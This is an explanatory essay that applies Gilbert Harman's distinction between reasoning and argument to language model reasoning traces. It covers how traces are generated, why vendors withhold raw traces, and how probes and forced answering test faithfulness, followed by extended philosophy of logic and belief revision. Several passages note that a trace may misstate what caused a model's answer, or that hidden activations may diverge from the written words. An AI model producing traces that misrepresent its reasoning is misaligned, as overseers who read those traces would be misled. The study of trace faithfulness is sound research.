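# Reasoning as change in view and argument as a finished product in language model traces

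## What a reasoning trace is, and the question about it

A reasoning trace, or chain of thought, is the step-by-step text that a language model writes before its final answer. A language model is a program that takes in text and continues it, and chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on such programs. Since 2024, developers have trained many models, called reasoning models, to write a long trace before answering.

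A typical reasoning trace looks like someone's working on scrap paper, with a first attempt, a doubt about it, a correction and a check. People who want to know why a model gave an answer may read the trace as an account of how the model got there. However, a text can give good grounds for an answer and still be a poor guide to where the answer came from. The philosopher Gilbert Harman drew a related distinction for human beings between reasoning, in which someone revises beliefs and plans, and argument, which anyone can judge without asking how its author arrived at it. Applying that distinction to a trace requires knowing how a model produces text.

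### One token at a time

Models work on tokens, which are short pieces of text such as words, parts of words, numbers or punctuation marks. Boman (2026), in *Localising Errors in Language Model Inference*, describes how models generate text as a loop. Software converts the user's question into a sequence of tokens. The model processes the sequence and scores every token in its vocabulary as a candidate for what comes next. A selection rule then picks either the token with the highest score or a random one weighted by the scores. The software appends that token to the sequence and runs the model again on the longer sequence. The loop stops when the model produces a token that marks the end or when it reaches a length limit.

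Suppose the sequence so far ends in "33 + 20 =". The model scores its whole vocabulary, "53" gets the highest score, and the rule selects it, so the input to the next run ends in "33 + 20 = 53". The model's parameters, the numbers fixed by training, are the same in every run, and only the input text changes.

Each token of a trace is input to everything the model writes afterwards, whereas the minutes of a meeting play no part in the meeting. Boman describes the written steps as a way to move hidden computation into a public sequence that the model can use again. The steps give the model extra runs in which to compute, and they store intermediate results. Boman adds that the content of a trace may be wrong, may misstate what caused the answer, and may have no effect on later computation. The paper is conceptual and reports no experiments, so these are possibilities that the procedure leaves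 open.

More than the text passes from one run to the next. While processing each token, the model computes many intermediate numbers, and software normally stores some of them for later runs to use. These numbers are computed from the same tokens, but they can hold information that the visible words at that point do not express. A model could in principle write "53" while the stored numbers already pointed to another answer.

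### From a prompting method to a trained habit

In 2022, users had to ask language models for written steps. According to Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, researchers found that the models answered simple logic and mathematics problems better if the prompt contained examples of written-out reasoning or just told the model to think step by step. The loop above may explain why. A model that must answer at once has to produce the right number in the first run after the question, while one that writes steps has many runs, with its partial results already in the sequence. As theoretical support, Boman cites a proof by William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal that intermediate tokens can enlarge the range of problems a model of the usual design can solve, by an amount that depends on how many tokens it may write.

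OpenAI's o1, released in 2024, was the first reasoning model in the present sense. It was trained to write out its steps without being asked. Developers typically train such models with reinforcement learning. They have the model attempt many problems, score the attempts, and adjust the parameters to make outputs like the high-scoring ones more likely. Mathematics and programming suit this method well because a computer can often check the results.

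The practice is now standard, and on some models the user cannot switch it off. Anthropic's documentation page *Thinking* lists several models, including Claude Opus 5.5, that reject any request to answer without a trace. OpenAI has the same restriction on GPT-6.2 Astra, and says a trace can run from a few hundred to tens of thousands of tokens, depending on the problem.

The companies describe these texts in terms of human thought. Anthropic's page describes Claude as restating the question, trying approaches, checking intermediate results and abandoning paths that fail. That is a fair description of how the texts read. Researchers disagree about whether it also describes what the model is doing, and some doubt that traces are reasoning at all.

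### Activations, raw trace, summary and answer

The phrase "the model's reasoning" can refer to any of four things, and a claim that is true of one may be false of another.

Activations are the numbers a model computes as it processes text, with a new set for each token at each of the model's many layers. A person who printed them out would see long lists of decimals, not words.

The raw trace is the text the model itself writes before its answer, token by token, in the loop described above. Of the four, only the raw trace can be called a "reasoning trace" without qualification.

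Companies usually show the summary to users who ask to see the model's thinking. According to Anthropic, a different model writes the summary, and the model that produced the raw trace never receives it, so the answer cannot depend on the summary. The summary may also omit things on purpose. OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss*, a guide for programmers, recommends that the summarizing model review the trace and block harmful content from reaching the user.

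The final answer is the text addressed to the user. It often includes an explanation, which the model writes anew after the trace ends.

An example in OpenAI's documentation shows how much these texts can differ. The question is what the capital of France is, and the answer is "The capital of France is Paris." The summary is four first-person sentences about wanting to be brief and perhaps adding a hint of the city's charm. It is a second model's paraphrase rather than the first model's own working, and the example doesn't include the raw trace, so a reader can't tell whether the first model wrote anything about charm or the summarizer added it.

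### What outsiders can see

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic withhold the raw traces of their leading commercial models, so outsiders can see only the final answer and a summary. OpenAI provides the summary only on request. Google says that its Gemini models generate full thoughts but that its programming interface returns only a summary. Anthropic has no setting that returns the raw text, and on its recent models the summary is off by default. Customers still pay for every token of the hidden trace. In longer exchanges they also receive an encrypted copy, which their software must return unchanged so that the model can continue from that point.

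The companies have given reasons. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* says that traces can contain information that the final answer leaves out, which makes them especially valuable to anyone training a rival model on another company's output. OpenAI's guide for gpt-oss adds that a raw trace may contain harmful material or reveal instructions that a service's operator wanted to keep private.

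It is easy to confuse a summary of a reasoning trace with the trace itself. In May 2026 an OpenAI model solved the unit distance problem, a famous open question in mathematics. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI told Quanta Magazine that the company had released the chain of thought and that anybody could look at it. But the magazine points out that OpenAI had released a "rewritten summary", which two human experts produced with the help of Codex, another OpenAI model. The summary may well be an excellent guide to the mathematics, but it is no evidence of what the raw trace looked like, including its false starts and their order.

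Some developers do show the trace. The Chinese developer DeepSeek describes in *Thinking Mode* a service that returns the chain of thought itself, in a separate field beside the answer. In one sample, the user asks about tomorrow's weather in Hangzhou. In the trace, the model writes that it needs the date before it can look up a forecast. Once the forecast arrives, it writes only that it has the result and should give it to the user. The answer then gives the temperatures and suggests a light jacket, which the trace had not mentioned.

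The other exception is open-weight models, whose developers publish the parameters so that anyone can run them on their own machines. OpenAI's gpt-oss models are open-weight, and the company offers their raw traces for analysis and safety research. Researchers can also see and alter an open-weight model's activations, which no outsider can do with a model that runs only on its developer's servers. A few outsiders have had more access than the public. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, access to their most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought.

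So most independent work that compares a trace with activations has to use open-weight models. These are often smaller than commercial models, and the researchers who spoke to Quanta Magazine accepted that some findings might not apply to the newest commercial systems.

### The counting problem

The question can be put with a small example. How many integers from 1 to 100 are divisible by 3 or 5? A reasoning model might write a trace like this one, which is invented but ordinary in style:

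1. There are 33 multiples of 3 up to 100, and 20 multiples of 5.
2. 33 + 20 = 53, so the answer is 53.
3. Wait, the multiples of 15 are in both groups, so I counted them twice.
4. There are 6 of those. 53 − 6 = 47.
5. Check: 27 are divisible by 3 only, 14 by 5 only, and 6 by both. 27 + 14 + 6 = 47.

The final answer would then be 47, which is correct. Here is a tidy proof of the same result:

> Of the integers from 1 to 100, 33 are divisible by 3, since 3 × 33 = 99, and 20 are divisible by 5, since 5 × 20 = 100. An integer is divisible by both 3 and 5 exactly when it is divisible by 15, and there are 6 of these, since 15 × 6 = 90 and 15 × 7 = 105. The sum 33 + 20 counts each of the 6 twice. So the number of integers divisible by 3 or 5 is 33 + 20 − 6 = 47.

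Both texts use the same three counts and end at 47. The trace gives 53 as the answer in line 2, and this is withdrawn two lines later, while the proof never gives 53 as the answer. The proof includes a warning against double counting, but readers can't tell from it whether its author had once made that mistake. Line 5 has no counterpart in the proof either, because nothing is left to establish after 47, though a person unsure of their work might well count again by another route.

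Is the trace something the process left behind, an argument for the answer, or both? The five lines alone are consistent with each possibility.

Perhaps the model would have answered 53 if someone had stopped it after line 2, and the words about multiples of 15 moved it towards 47. In that case, the trace is a record of what happened, in the order it happened.

Or perhaps the model was going to output 47 from the start. Problems like this one are common in textbooks, and so are worked solutions in which the writer makes the usual mistake and then corrects it. The mistake in line 2 and the "wait" in line 3 would then be features of that style of writing, and the lines would be a justification, a text that gives grounds for an answer whether or not those grounds produced it. The grounds would be just as good, since 33 + 20 − 6 is 47 either way.

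The model might also have had no settled answer until it wrote the 6 in line 4 and then used it. In that case, the subtraction would be both a step by which the model reached 47 and a reader's reason for accepting 47.

The words of the trace are the same in all three cases, so reading it more closely will not decide between them. The cases differ in the answer the model was disposed to give at each point in the trace, and researchers have two main methods of finding that out.

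A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to read one piece of information, such as the coming answer, from a model's activations. If the counting question were multiple choice, with 47 and 53 among the options, a probe applied at the end of line 2 would estimate which option the model was going to choose, regardless of what the model had just written.

Forced answering means cutting a trace short and making the model answer at that point. Researchers could stop the example after line 2 and again after line 3, then compare those answers with the full trace's answer of 47.

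## Reasoning as change in view

Probing and forced answering both test whether the answer a model would give changes as it writes. The philosopher Gilbert Harman defined human reasoning by a similar kind of change. In *Logic and Reasoning*, Harman (1984) described it as a procedure for revising one's beliefs.

Suppose a woman works through the counting problem on paper. She adds 33 and 20 and comes to believe the answer is 53. Then she remembers the multiples of 15, gives up that belief, and comes to believe the answer is 47. In Harman's sense, her reasoning consists of these changes in what she believes. The proof she might write afterwards is an argument, and she could have copied it from a textbook without changing her mind about anything.

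Harman thought that people tend to confuse reasoning with argument. Part of the confusion is verbal, since each word can mean either something people do or an abstract structure, as Harman (2011) noted in *Moral Reasoning*, a lecture handout. Harman denied that logic is the theory of how to reason. Logic is about which arguments are valid, so it would obviously be that theory if reasoning were just argument.

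### Rules of logic and rules for changing beliefs

Harman's 1984 paper does not number its premises, but the argument comes to this:

1. Rules of logic hold without exception.
2. Rules of reasoning are rules about what to start or stop believing, given what one believes already.
3. Any rule of reasoning modelled on a rule of logic has exceptions.
4. So rules of logic are not rules of reasoning.

Harman's main example is modus ponens, the principle that p and "if p then q" together imply q. "It is raining" and "if it is raining, the picnic is off" imply "the picnic is off". The implication holds whether or not anyone believes the propositions, but logicians often phrase it as an instruction, "from p and if p then q, infer q", which makes it look like advice to a thinker. The corresponding rule for a thinker would be that anyone who believes both p and "if p then q" may infer q. Harman argues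 that this rule and related ones have exceptions.

One exception to the rule that a person may believe whatever their beliefs imply arises when the conclusion is absurd. A man wakes from a nap and looks at the kitchen clock. He believes that the clock is right, and that if it is right, it is three in the morning. But sunlight is pouring through the window, so he should stop trusting the clock rather than infer that it is three in the morning. Modus ponens still holds, because the two propositions do imply the conclusion, so if the conclusion is false, at least one of them is false too.

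Other conclusions are true but not worth drawing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Normative Status of Logic* gives the example of someone who correctly believes that he is wearing blue socks. It follows that he is wearing blue socks or pigs can fly, that he is wearing blue socks or the moon is made of cheese, and so on without end. Harman's principle of Clutter Avoidance, which Balcerak Jackson, DiDomenico and Lota (2022) quote in *In Defense of Clutter*, is that "one should not clutter one's mind with trivialities". The principle applies to explicit beliefs, the ones a person stores. People also believe countless things implicitly, because their explicit beliefs obviously imply them. Almost everyone believes in this way that 10,002 + 1 = 10,003.

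The rule "Avoid inconsistency!" has exceptions too, even though it only concerns what not to believe. You might remember posting a letter on Monday, buying its stamp on Wednesday, and the letter carrying that stamp when you posted it. These memories can't all be right, but if they seem equally clear and you can't check them, it may be best to keep all three for now and avoid relying on them for anything important. Harman thinks most people should treat many logical paradoxes the same way, living with the contradiction while keeping it fairly isolated. He adds that a sensible person believes that at least one of his or her beliefs is false, which means that person's beliefs cannot all be true together.

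The last exception concerns probability. A couple invite twenty people to a party and believe of each guest that he or she will come. Suppose each guest has a 95 per cent chance of coming, independently of the others. The twenty beliefs together imply that everyone will come, but the chance of that is 0.95²⁰, or about 36 per cent. Someone who always accepted what their beliefs imply would come to believe many improbable things.

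Harman rejects the idea that people should drop flat belief altogether and work with probabilities, because the number of probabilities a person would need grows exponentially with the number of propositions. Thirty propositions can combine into more than a billion conjunctions, and a full probabilistic reasoner needs a value for each. He concludes that finite creatures can reason this way only in special cases.

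Harman accepts that "avoid inconsistency" holds other things being equal, despite its exceptions, but he doubts whether this gives logic a special place. Other things being equal, people should also not keep believing things they know to be physically or chemically impossible together. But someone who knows that two beliefs are physically incompatible presumably has beliefs about physics that contradict the two together, so perhaps every such case comes down to inconsistency, though Harman said he was not sure.

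Harman more confidently rejected a well-known argument for giving logic a special role. In a story by Lewis Carroll, a tortoise accepts A and B but not Z, which follows from them. Achilles persuades him to accept that if A and B, then Z. The tortoise still refuses Z, however many further principles he grants. Some readers conclude that logic must include rules of inference as well as truths. Harman pointed out that the tortoise could accept the rule "from A and B infer Z" and still refuse Z. The tortoise lacks a readiness to draw the conclusion, and every inference requires that readiness, whether or not it has anything to do with logic.

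### How a view should change

Harman proposed in 1984 that people infer the best overall view they can reach from the view they have, as an alternative to the idea that logic supplies the rules of reasoning. He named three factors that affect which view is best: conservatism, coherence and the satisfaction of desires.

Conservatism means changing your view only when you have a positive reason, and keeping any necessary changes small. Coherence is largely a matter of explaining more and leaving less unexplained. It also involves avoiding inconsistency, which Harman treats as an extreme form of incoherence. The two factors can conflict, which explains the example of the letter and the stamp. Removing the contradiction would make your view more coherent, but you would have to drop a clear memory without knowing whether it was the right one to give up.

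Harman (1986) developed the account in *Change in View*. Feldman's (1989) review lists the book's five main principles for revising beliefs. Two of them are Clutter Avoidance and a principle against inconsistency. Under the Interest Condition, a person adds a belief only if she is interested in whether it is true. Under the Get Back Principle, she should not give up a belief that she could immediately infer again. The Minimal Change Principle requires her to make the smallest revision that the other principles allow, and Harman measures the size of a revision by counting the explicit beliefs added and dropped.

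When the woman with the counting problem remembers the multiples of 15, she could in theory escape the conflict by giving up her belief that there are 20 multiples of 5 up to 100. That would be pointless, because she would immediately infer it again from 5 × 20 = 100. So she gives up 53 as the total and keeps the two counts. Because she wants the total, she works out how many multiples of 15 there are. She does not form a belief about the multiples of 17, though she easily could.

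Feldman notes that Harman does not say how to compare the coherence of two whole systems of belief. In the book, beliefs cohere through "connections of intelligibility", mainly when one explains another. One system might be more coherent than another because it has more of these connections, or because a higher proportion of its beliefs are connected. Without a measure of coherence, the theory is hard to apply when the options are close.

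Conservatism also determines whether people should keep beliefs whose origins they have forgotten. Under what Harman calls a foundations theory, people must keep track of their reasons and abandon any belief whose reasons they have lost. He objects that people can't remember most of their reasons, and that trying to would clutter their minds, so they would have to give up most of what they believe. He prefers a coherence theory, in which a person may keep a belief unless she positively believes that her reasons for it were bad.

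Feldman argues that Harman overlooked the possibility that a new justification can replace a forgotten one. In 1989 Feldman no longer knew how he had learned that Mario Cuomo was governor of New York. But he knew that his beliefs about prominent politicians were usually right and that nobody had corrected him lately, and this gave him a new justification. He then imagines believing that next Sunday will be sunny, with no forecast behind the belief and no general reason to trust himself on the point. Feldman thinks this belief is unjustified, but that Harman's theory lets him keep it.

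The picnic case is strong, but Harman could answer that he is asking a different question. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes him as describing his conservatism as "methodological advice of a sort a person can take". Someone who has a belief but can't remember its source must decide whether to do anything about it, which is a separate matter from whether the belief would pass an outsider's test of justification. But someone about to plan a picnic could take Feldman's advice too, by checking the forecast.

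For Harman, desires affect belief indirectly. They help determine which questions are worth answering, and so which of the endless consequences of one's beliefs are worth drawing. The uses a person has for beliefs also favour conclusions about how to get what she wants. But Harman does not think that wanting something to be true is a reason to believe it. According to the 2011 handout, wanting something to happen is a reason to decide to make it happen, but not a reason to believe that it has happened.

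Desires matter more directly in practical reasoning, the reasoned revision of plans and intentions. Harman set this aside in 1984 to concentrate on beliefs, but *Change in View* has two chapters on it. Suppose a man who means to drive to work hears that the bridge is closed and decides to take the train. In Harman's sense, replacing one intention with another is reasoning just as much as changing a belief is. But practical reasoning allows arbitrary choices that reasoning about beliefs does not. If two equally good trains leave at the same time, the man has to pick one arbitrarily, whereas if he has equally good evidence that his keys are in the car and that they are at the office, he may not arbitrarily believe that they are in the car.

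According to Feldman, the book also opposes the view that someone deciding what to do must weigh every foreseeable effect. There are always more effects to consider, so simple methods of deciding may serve people better. Feldman agrees, but observes that this doesn't excuse anyone from weighing the effects they do foresee.

### A role for argument, and why the theory collapsed

People do use arguments when they reason. Writing proofs, doing sums and listing considerations often helps. Harman felt, "perhaps irrationally", that logic must have something special to do with reasoning, and in the second half of his 1984 paper he tries to find out what.

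He began with implication, since each step of a valid argument amounts to recognizing that some propositions imply another. An obvious answer to why it should matter to a reasoner that her beliefs A and B imply C is circular. The answer is that she wants true beliefs, and if A and B are true then so is C. To use it, she has to infer "C is true" from "A and B are true" and "A and B imply C", which is the kind of inference the answer was meant to explain.

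Harman suggested that implication matters because explanation matters. People explain something by showing that it follows from other things, and they reason to make their views more coherent by explaining more. So he proposed that whenever someone infers a conclusion because her beliefs imply it, she accepts the argument from those beliefs as an explanation of the conclusion.

An example from the philosopher Sylvain Bromberger seems to refute this. He had observed that anyone who knows two of a flagpole's height, the length of its shadow and the angle of the sun can work out the third. When the sun is 45 degrees above the horizon, a ten-metre pole casts a ten-metre shadow on level ground. The pole and the sun explain the shadow. Someone who measures the shadow can also infer that the pole is ten metres high, but the shadow does not seem to explain the pole's height.

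Harman's other example raises the same problem without any physics. Suppose you know that a man in a red shirt has been up Mount Whitney, and then learn that he is Jack. You can infer that Jack has been up Mount Whitney. This is a good way to learn something about Jack, but it doesn't explain why he went up the mountain.

Harman replied that some explanations give the cause of something, while others explain why it is true. The red shirt had nothing to do with Jack's decision to climb, but the argument does in a way explain why it is true that he climbed. Mathematics is full of explanations of the second kind, since nothing causes there to be no greatest prime number. Harman's daughter gave him another example when she said that Aaron was her cousin "because his father is your brother". Harman was unhappy with the terminology, and he allowed readers to take him as claiming only that arguments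 can connect propositions in ways that make a person's beliefs more coherent.

Harman had given argument a role in reasoning, but to give logic a special role, he had to show that logical implications were special among the implications that help people reason. He supposed that people see some implications immediately, without intermediate steps, and that the basic rules of logic are among these. He then needed an independent test of which implications are logical. "Today is Friday, so tomorrow is Saturday" is obvious, but it is unclear whether it belongs to logic. Harman looked for a test in grammar. Logical words such as "and" belong to small classes that rarely gain new members, while the class that contains "between" is large and open. But different analyses of English grammar gave different boundaries for logic, and the theory made no testable prediction.

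To make it testable, he added the bold hypothesis that every immediately intelligible implication expressed in language is a logical one. Any apparent exception would have to depend on an obvious premise that the speaker left out. Psychologists could then learn something about the logic of English by studying which implications people find obvious.

The hypothesis failed on sentences like "Mary knows that the shop is shut, so the shop is shut". People find this inference immediately obvious, and would even if the known statement were much longer. But "know" is not a logical word by the grammatical test, because it belongs to a large, open class with "believe", "hope" and "fear". The inference would therefore need an unstated premise about knowledge. In standard logic, whose variables stand for objects, a finite theory of knowledge would need longer derivations for more complicated known statements,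 so the inference should become less obvious as they become more complicated, but it doesn't. The single premise "for all P, if someone knows that P, then P" would solve the problem, but P there takes the place of a whole sentence, and Harman doubted that ordinary English can express this.

He therefore gave up the bold hypothesis. Without it he could not say where logic begins and ends, and he had no definite claim to make about its special role. He wrote, "This attempt to make sense of that idea ends in failure".

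The failure was narrower than that sentence suggests. Harman found no reason to think that logic has a privileged place in reasoning, but the flagpole and shop sign examples don't show that arguments cannot help people reason. The book kept the idea that they can. One of its chapters, which Harman (2012) reissued under the title *Change in View*, contains a Principle of Immediate Implication, under which the fact that one's beliefs immediately imply something can be a reason to believe it. "Immediately" is a psychological term here that covers the step from "today is Friday" to "tomorrow is Saturday" as well as modus ponens.

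### Principles that link logic to belief

Several philosophers have tried to restore the connection between logic and reasoning that Harman disputed. John MacFarlane, in a 2004 paper discussed at length in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, proposed doing this with a bridge principle, a general principle linking facts about what follows from what to claims about what people ought to believe. He sorted the candidates by three choices. A principle can concern what people ought to believe, may believe or have reason to believe. It can concern believing the conclusion or merely not disbelieving it. The "ought" can apply to the conclusion alone, to the premises and conclusion separately, or to the whole combination. These choices yield eighteen possible principles, and Harman had attacked one of the simplest.

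The third choice, which Hartry Field proposes in the first half of Field and Milne (2009), *The Normative Role of Logic*, handles the case of the man and the clock by applying the "ought" to the whole combination of beliefs. The man ought not to believe the two premises without believing the conclusion. He can satisfy this by believing that it is three in the morning or by giving up his trust in the clock, and the sunlight will lead him to give up his trust in the clock.

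For the remaining exceptions, Field turns to degrees of belief, written P(A) for a person's confidence in A on a scale from 0 to 1. If premises A₁ to Aₙ together obviously entail B, then a person's confidence should satisfy

P(B) ≥ P(A₁) + … + P(Aₙ) − (n − 1).

Doubt about the conclusion should be no greater than the sum of the doubts about the premises. Someone who is 95 per cent sure of each of two premises should be at least 90 per cent sure of what they jointly entail. For the twenty party guests, doubts of 5 per cent each add up to 100 per cent, so the couple need not have any confidence that everyone will come.

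The formula also limits confidence in inconsistent beliefs. Premises that can't all be true entail a contradiction, which deserves no confidence, so the total confidence in n such premises can be at most n − 1. For the three memories about the letter, the average can be at most two thirds, well below clear conviction. For an author who makes 300 careful claims in a book and also believes that at least one of them is wrong, the limit is 300 across 301 beliefs, an average above 99.6 per cent. So Field can accept what is most plausible in Harman's point about fallible people, but he asks for more than Harman does in small cases. Harman lets you keep believing all three memories as long as you don't draw further conclusions from them, whereas under Field's principle you should become less sure once you have seen the conflict.

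Field deals with clutter by applying the principle only when the premises and the conclusion are in question, so nobody has to form an opinion about blue socks and flying pigs until someone raises the matter. He also limits the principle to obvious entailments, since nobody can see all the consequences of their beliefs. Before the mathematician Giuseppe Peano showed how to draw a continuous curve through every point of a square, any sensible person would have thought it impossible. That belief was rational, even though it was inconsistent with other things mathematicians accepted.

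Feldman defends a similar restriction against an argument in Harman's book. Harman argues that if people should believe the obvious consequences of their beliefs, they should believe all the logical consequences, because a series of obvious steps can lead to any of them. Feldman replies that if P obviously implies Q, and Q obviously implies R, someone who believes P should believe Q but need not believe R until she believes Q. This answers Harman's argument, but even the restricted principle conflicts with Clutter Avoidance unless it also has a condition like Field's about which questions have come up.

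Harman has two replies left. The first is that these principles may not be specific to logic. Someone who believes that a car is red ought not to deny that it is coloured, and that implication depends on what "red" means, not on logical form. According to the encyclopedia, Field and MacFarlane don't need logic to be unique in this respect. They can defend a link between logic and belief while allowing that other implications have the same link. Harman's claim that logic is not *specially* relevant would survive, though it would matter less.

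The second is more serious for anyone interested in reasoning as a process. A principle that covers the whole combination rules out certain patterns of belief at a given moment, but it includes no instruction for getting out of them. A man who broke the rule by trusting his clock against the daylight would learn from it only that he had to give something up. Harman's conservatism and coherence are meant to determine what he should give up.

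This may mean that the two sides are answering different questions. Steinberger (2018) argues in *Three ways in which logic might be normative* that the debate has conflated distinct roles logic could have. A standard for judging someone's beliefs from outside need not be usable as guidance by that person, just as the offside rule in football determines whether a goal stands but isn't advice on how to score. Logic looks much stronger as a standard for judging beliefs than as guidance for forming them. Steinberger thinks Harman's challenge can be met.

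Niko Kolodny gives logic a smaller role than Field does. He doubts that there is any separate requirement of consistency. In his view, when someone holds contradictory beliefs, the fault is that at least one of them goes against the evidence, and that belief would be just as faulty alone. According to the encyclopedia, logic may still constrain belief indirectly, because evidence for a proposition should also count as evidence for whatever it entails.

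Field also attacks Harman's view that logic is a science, like physics, that studies which forms of argument must preserve truth. If a mathematical theory could prove that all its axioms are true and that all its rules preserve truth, it could prove its own consistency, and Kurt Gödel showed that no sufficiently strong consistent theory can do that. So a theory that can express general claims about truth has to reject, or leave out, the claim that its own axioms are true or that its own rules always preserve truth. Field concludes that calling an argument valid must partly be a claim about how it should constrain belief. If he is right, Harman cannot treat logic as a body of truths with no built-in connection to belief. Harman's account of reasoning would not have to change, because it depends on the exceptions and not on any theory of what logic is.

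### Reasoning without a change of belief

Knorpp (1997), in *The Relevance of Logic to Reasoning and Belief Revision*, objects to defining reasoning as change in view. He holds that genuine reasoning is not always belief revision, and that logic is extremely relevant to both.

Reasoning from a supposition looks like a good case for him. Two people at a party suppose, for the sake of argument, that they miss the last bus. They would need a taxi, which costs forty pounds, and they have twenty between them. Neither believes they will miss the bus, so neither believes they will need a taxi, yet they are plainly reasoning.

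Harman can reply that someone who supposes they will miss the bus and reasons from there still changes their view, although the supposition never becomes part of it. By the end they believe that if they miss the bus they will be stuck, and they may have formed a plan to leave at eleven. According to the 2011 handout, reasoning may involve accepting an abstract structure as a valid argument, and the conclusion a person reaches need not be the conclusion of that argument. In this example, the argument ends with the person unable to get home, while the person concludes that they should watch the time.

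The reply explains the outcome of their reasoning better than the steps that lead to it. While the two of them are working out what follows from missing the bus, Harman's first exception doesn't apply in the usual way. They can't respond to an unwelcome consequence by giving up their belief in the supposition, because they don't believe it. They hold it fixed and work out its consequences, and the rules for doing that look much like rules of implication. Knorpp's claim about the relevance of logic is most plausible here, and proof by contradiction depends on the same practice. The definition of reasoning as change in view also has trouble with people who think through something familiar and finish with exactly the beliefs they started with. One can say that they have deliberately kept their view, but then "change in view" is a name for the subject and no longer literally describes every case.

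Feldman's remaining complaint is that Harman never makes clear what good reasoning is for. A politician may change her view to match that of the voters. If an employer rewarded people for holding many trivial beliefs, they would have some reason to collect them. Harman makes many claims about how people ought to reason, but Feldman can't tell whether considerations like these bear on them. Harman's later distinction between reasons to decide and reasons to believe partly answers this, since a reward would be a reason to try to acquire the beliefs without being evidence that they are true. But his own case against clutter is also practical, since it depends on the resources needed to store beliefs, not on their being false.

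### The marks of a process

Even if Field is right about logic and Knorpp about suppositions, reasoning is still something a person does over time, not a structure of propositions. The order of its steps may differ from the order of any argument it produces. A detective may suspect the gardener before she finds the evidence, then begin her report with the evidence and end by naming the gardener.

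Reasoning is also done by a particular person, whereas the premises of an argument need not be anyone's beliefs. Two people who disagree can examine the same argument. But whether and how the man with the kitchen clock ought to change his mind depends on what else he believes and wants. His wife already knows that the clock stopped last week, so she has no belief to revise.

Reasoning can remove beliefs. In Harman's words, "There is subtracting as well as adding." When the woman with the counting problem gave up 53, she had one fewer belief, and an hour later she may not remember having held it. Adding a premise to a valid argument never makes it invalid, but learning a new fact can be a good reason to stop believing something.

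A reasoner also stops for a reason, good or bad. In a later paper on the practical side of reasoning about what to believe, Harman points out that practical considerations bear on whether to look into a question, how long to spend on it and when to stop. The woman might check 47 by a second method if she were sitting an examination, but not if she were only curious. Her written work supports 47 equally well in either case. Whether she should go on depends on how much a mistake would matter and what else she has to do that afternoon.

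## Arguments and proofs as finished products

A teacher marking the woman's written proof asks whether its premises are true and whether its conclusion follows from them. One premise is that 33 of the integers from 1 to 100 are divisible by 3, and the conclusion is that 47 are divisible by 3 or 5. Both questions are about the proof itself, so the teacher does not need to know how often the woman checked it.

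An argument in this sense is a set of premises and a conclusion they are meant to support. It is valid if the premises could not all be true while the conclusion was false, and sound if it is valid and its premises are true. "All whales are fish, and all fish lay eggs, so all whales lay eggs" is valid but unsound, whether a biology teacher writes it on the board as an exercise without believing it or a child writes it in earnest.

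Each step in a proof may rely only on earlier steps, but this order of dependence need not match the order in which anyone thought of them. In the tidy proof for the counting problem, the 6 multiples of 15 come after the 33 and the 20. The 6 doesn't depend on the other two counts, so the author could have put it first, and its position is no clue to when she thought of it.

Many good arguments are not valid. A detective who finds the gardener's boot prints under a window has some reason to think the gardener stood there, though someone may have borrowed the boots. The strength of this reason depends on further facts, such as whether the gardener lends his boots. Anyone assessing the argument has to consider those facts, but the detective's state of mind doesn't matter.

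### Activities and structures

Harman noted that "argument" and "reasoning" have a double meaning, which is easy to hear in ordinary speech. Two neighbours can have an hour-long argument about a hedge, and a lawyer's argument can have a gap in its second premise. "Her reasoning took all afternoon" describes something she did, while "her reasoning has a mistake in the third line" describes what she wrote.

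Argumentation theory, the study of how people argue, makes a similar distinction. Daniel O'Keefe's *Two Concepts of Argument* (1977) separates the argument that one person makes from the argument that two people have, and later theorists often speak of argument as product and argument as process. Trudy Govier's textbook *A Practical Study of Argument* is mostly about the product, which is a set of claims, some of which a person puts forward to support another.

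The process that argumentation theorists have in mind usually takes place between people, whereas a person can reason alone. In the 2011 handout, Harman likewise distinguishes arguing in a dispute, reasoning in a discussion, and reasoning by oneself. He also doubts that the process usually has a product, saying that most reasoning does not seem to involve an abstract argument and that people are bad at constructing them.

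Even where there is an argument, it may run in a different direction from the reasoning. Suppose the detective concludes that the gardener is guilty because that would best explain the boot prints, the missing key and the trampled roses. The argument starts from the gardener's guilt, which is her conclusion, and ends with the evidence, which she already knew.

In his handout, Harman also asks whether deductive arguments justify their conclusions. He answers no, because deductive logic is not a theory about what justifies what. The whale argument supports his answer, since it is valid but nobody should believe its conclusion. Even a sound argument does not justify its conclusion to someone who has no reason to accept its premises. Still, a proof can justify a claim to people who have reason to accept its premises, which is enough to call the counting proof a justification of 47. This condition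 is easy to overlook in mathematics, because readers mostly accept the same premises.

### Finding a proof and presenting it

In *Experience and Prediction* (1938), the philosopher Hans Reichenbach drew a related distinction between how a thinker finds a theorem and how the same thinker presents it to the public. He called these the context of discovery and the context of justification. He left discovery to psychology, and thought the theory of knowledge should deal with a cleaned-up version of people's thinking, in which each step is justified, whether or not anyone actually thought that way.

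Logicians also distinguish proving as an act from a proof as an object, as in the title of Göran Sundholm's 1998 paper, *Proofs as Acts and Proofs as Objects*. The object is a sequence or tree of formulas that obeys fixed rules. A computer program can check it line by line, and it would exist as a mathematical structure even if nobody ever wrote it down. In lectures in Siena in 1983, the logician Per Martin-Löf held that a proof of a judgment is first of all the act of coming to see that the judgment is evident.

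A student who reads the counting proof and sees why each line holds carries out an act of proving, though she discovers nothing. If she copies the proof into her notebook without understanding it, she has the object but has not performed the act. On Martin-Löf's view, the object is valuable because people can use it to perform the act. Most mathematicians use "proof" to mean the object, and the definition at the start of this section follows them.

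### Suppositions, copies and guesses

Proof by contradiction looks at first like a counterexample to the distinction between reasoning and argument, because the author takes up a proposition and then drops it. For example, five friends spend a total of £100 on dinner. To prove that at least one spent £20 or more, suppose that each spent less than £20. Then together they spent less than £100, which contradicts the total, so at least one spent £20 or more.

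The proof contains the line "each of them spent less than £20" and ends with its negation. Its author never believed that line, and she had probably accepted the conclusion before she began. Logicians say that the proof discharges the supposition, which means that the conclusion does not depend on it. Discharge is a relation between lines of the proof, and no event in anybody's mind has to correspond to it.

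The counting trace also includes a claim that is later rejected, the answer of 53 in line 2. Deleting the words "so the answer is 53" would improve the argument, since the other lines support 47 just as well without that mistake. But the dinner proof fails without the supposition that everyone spent less than £20, because its next line is then false.

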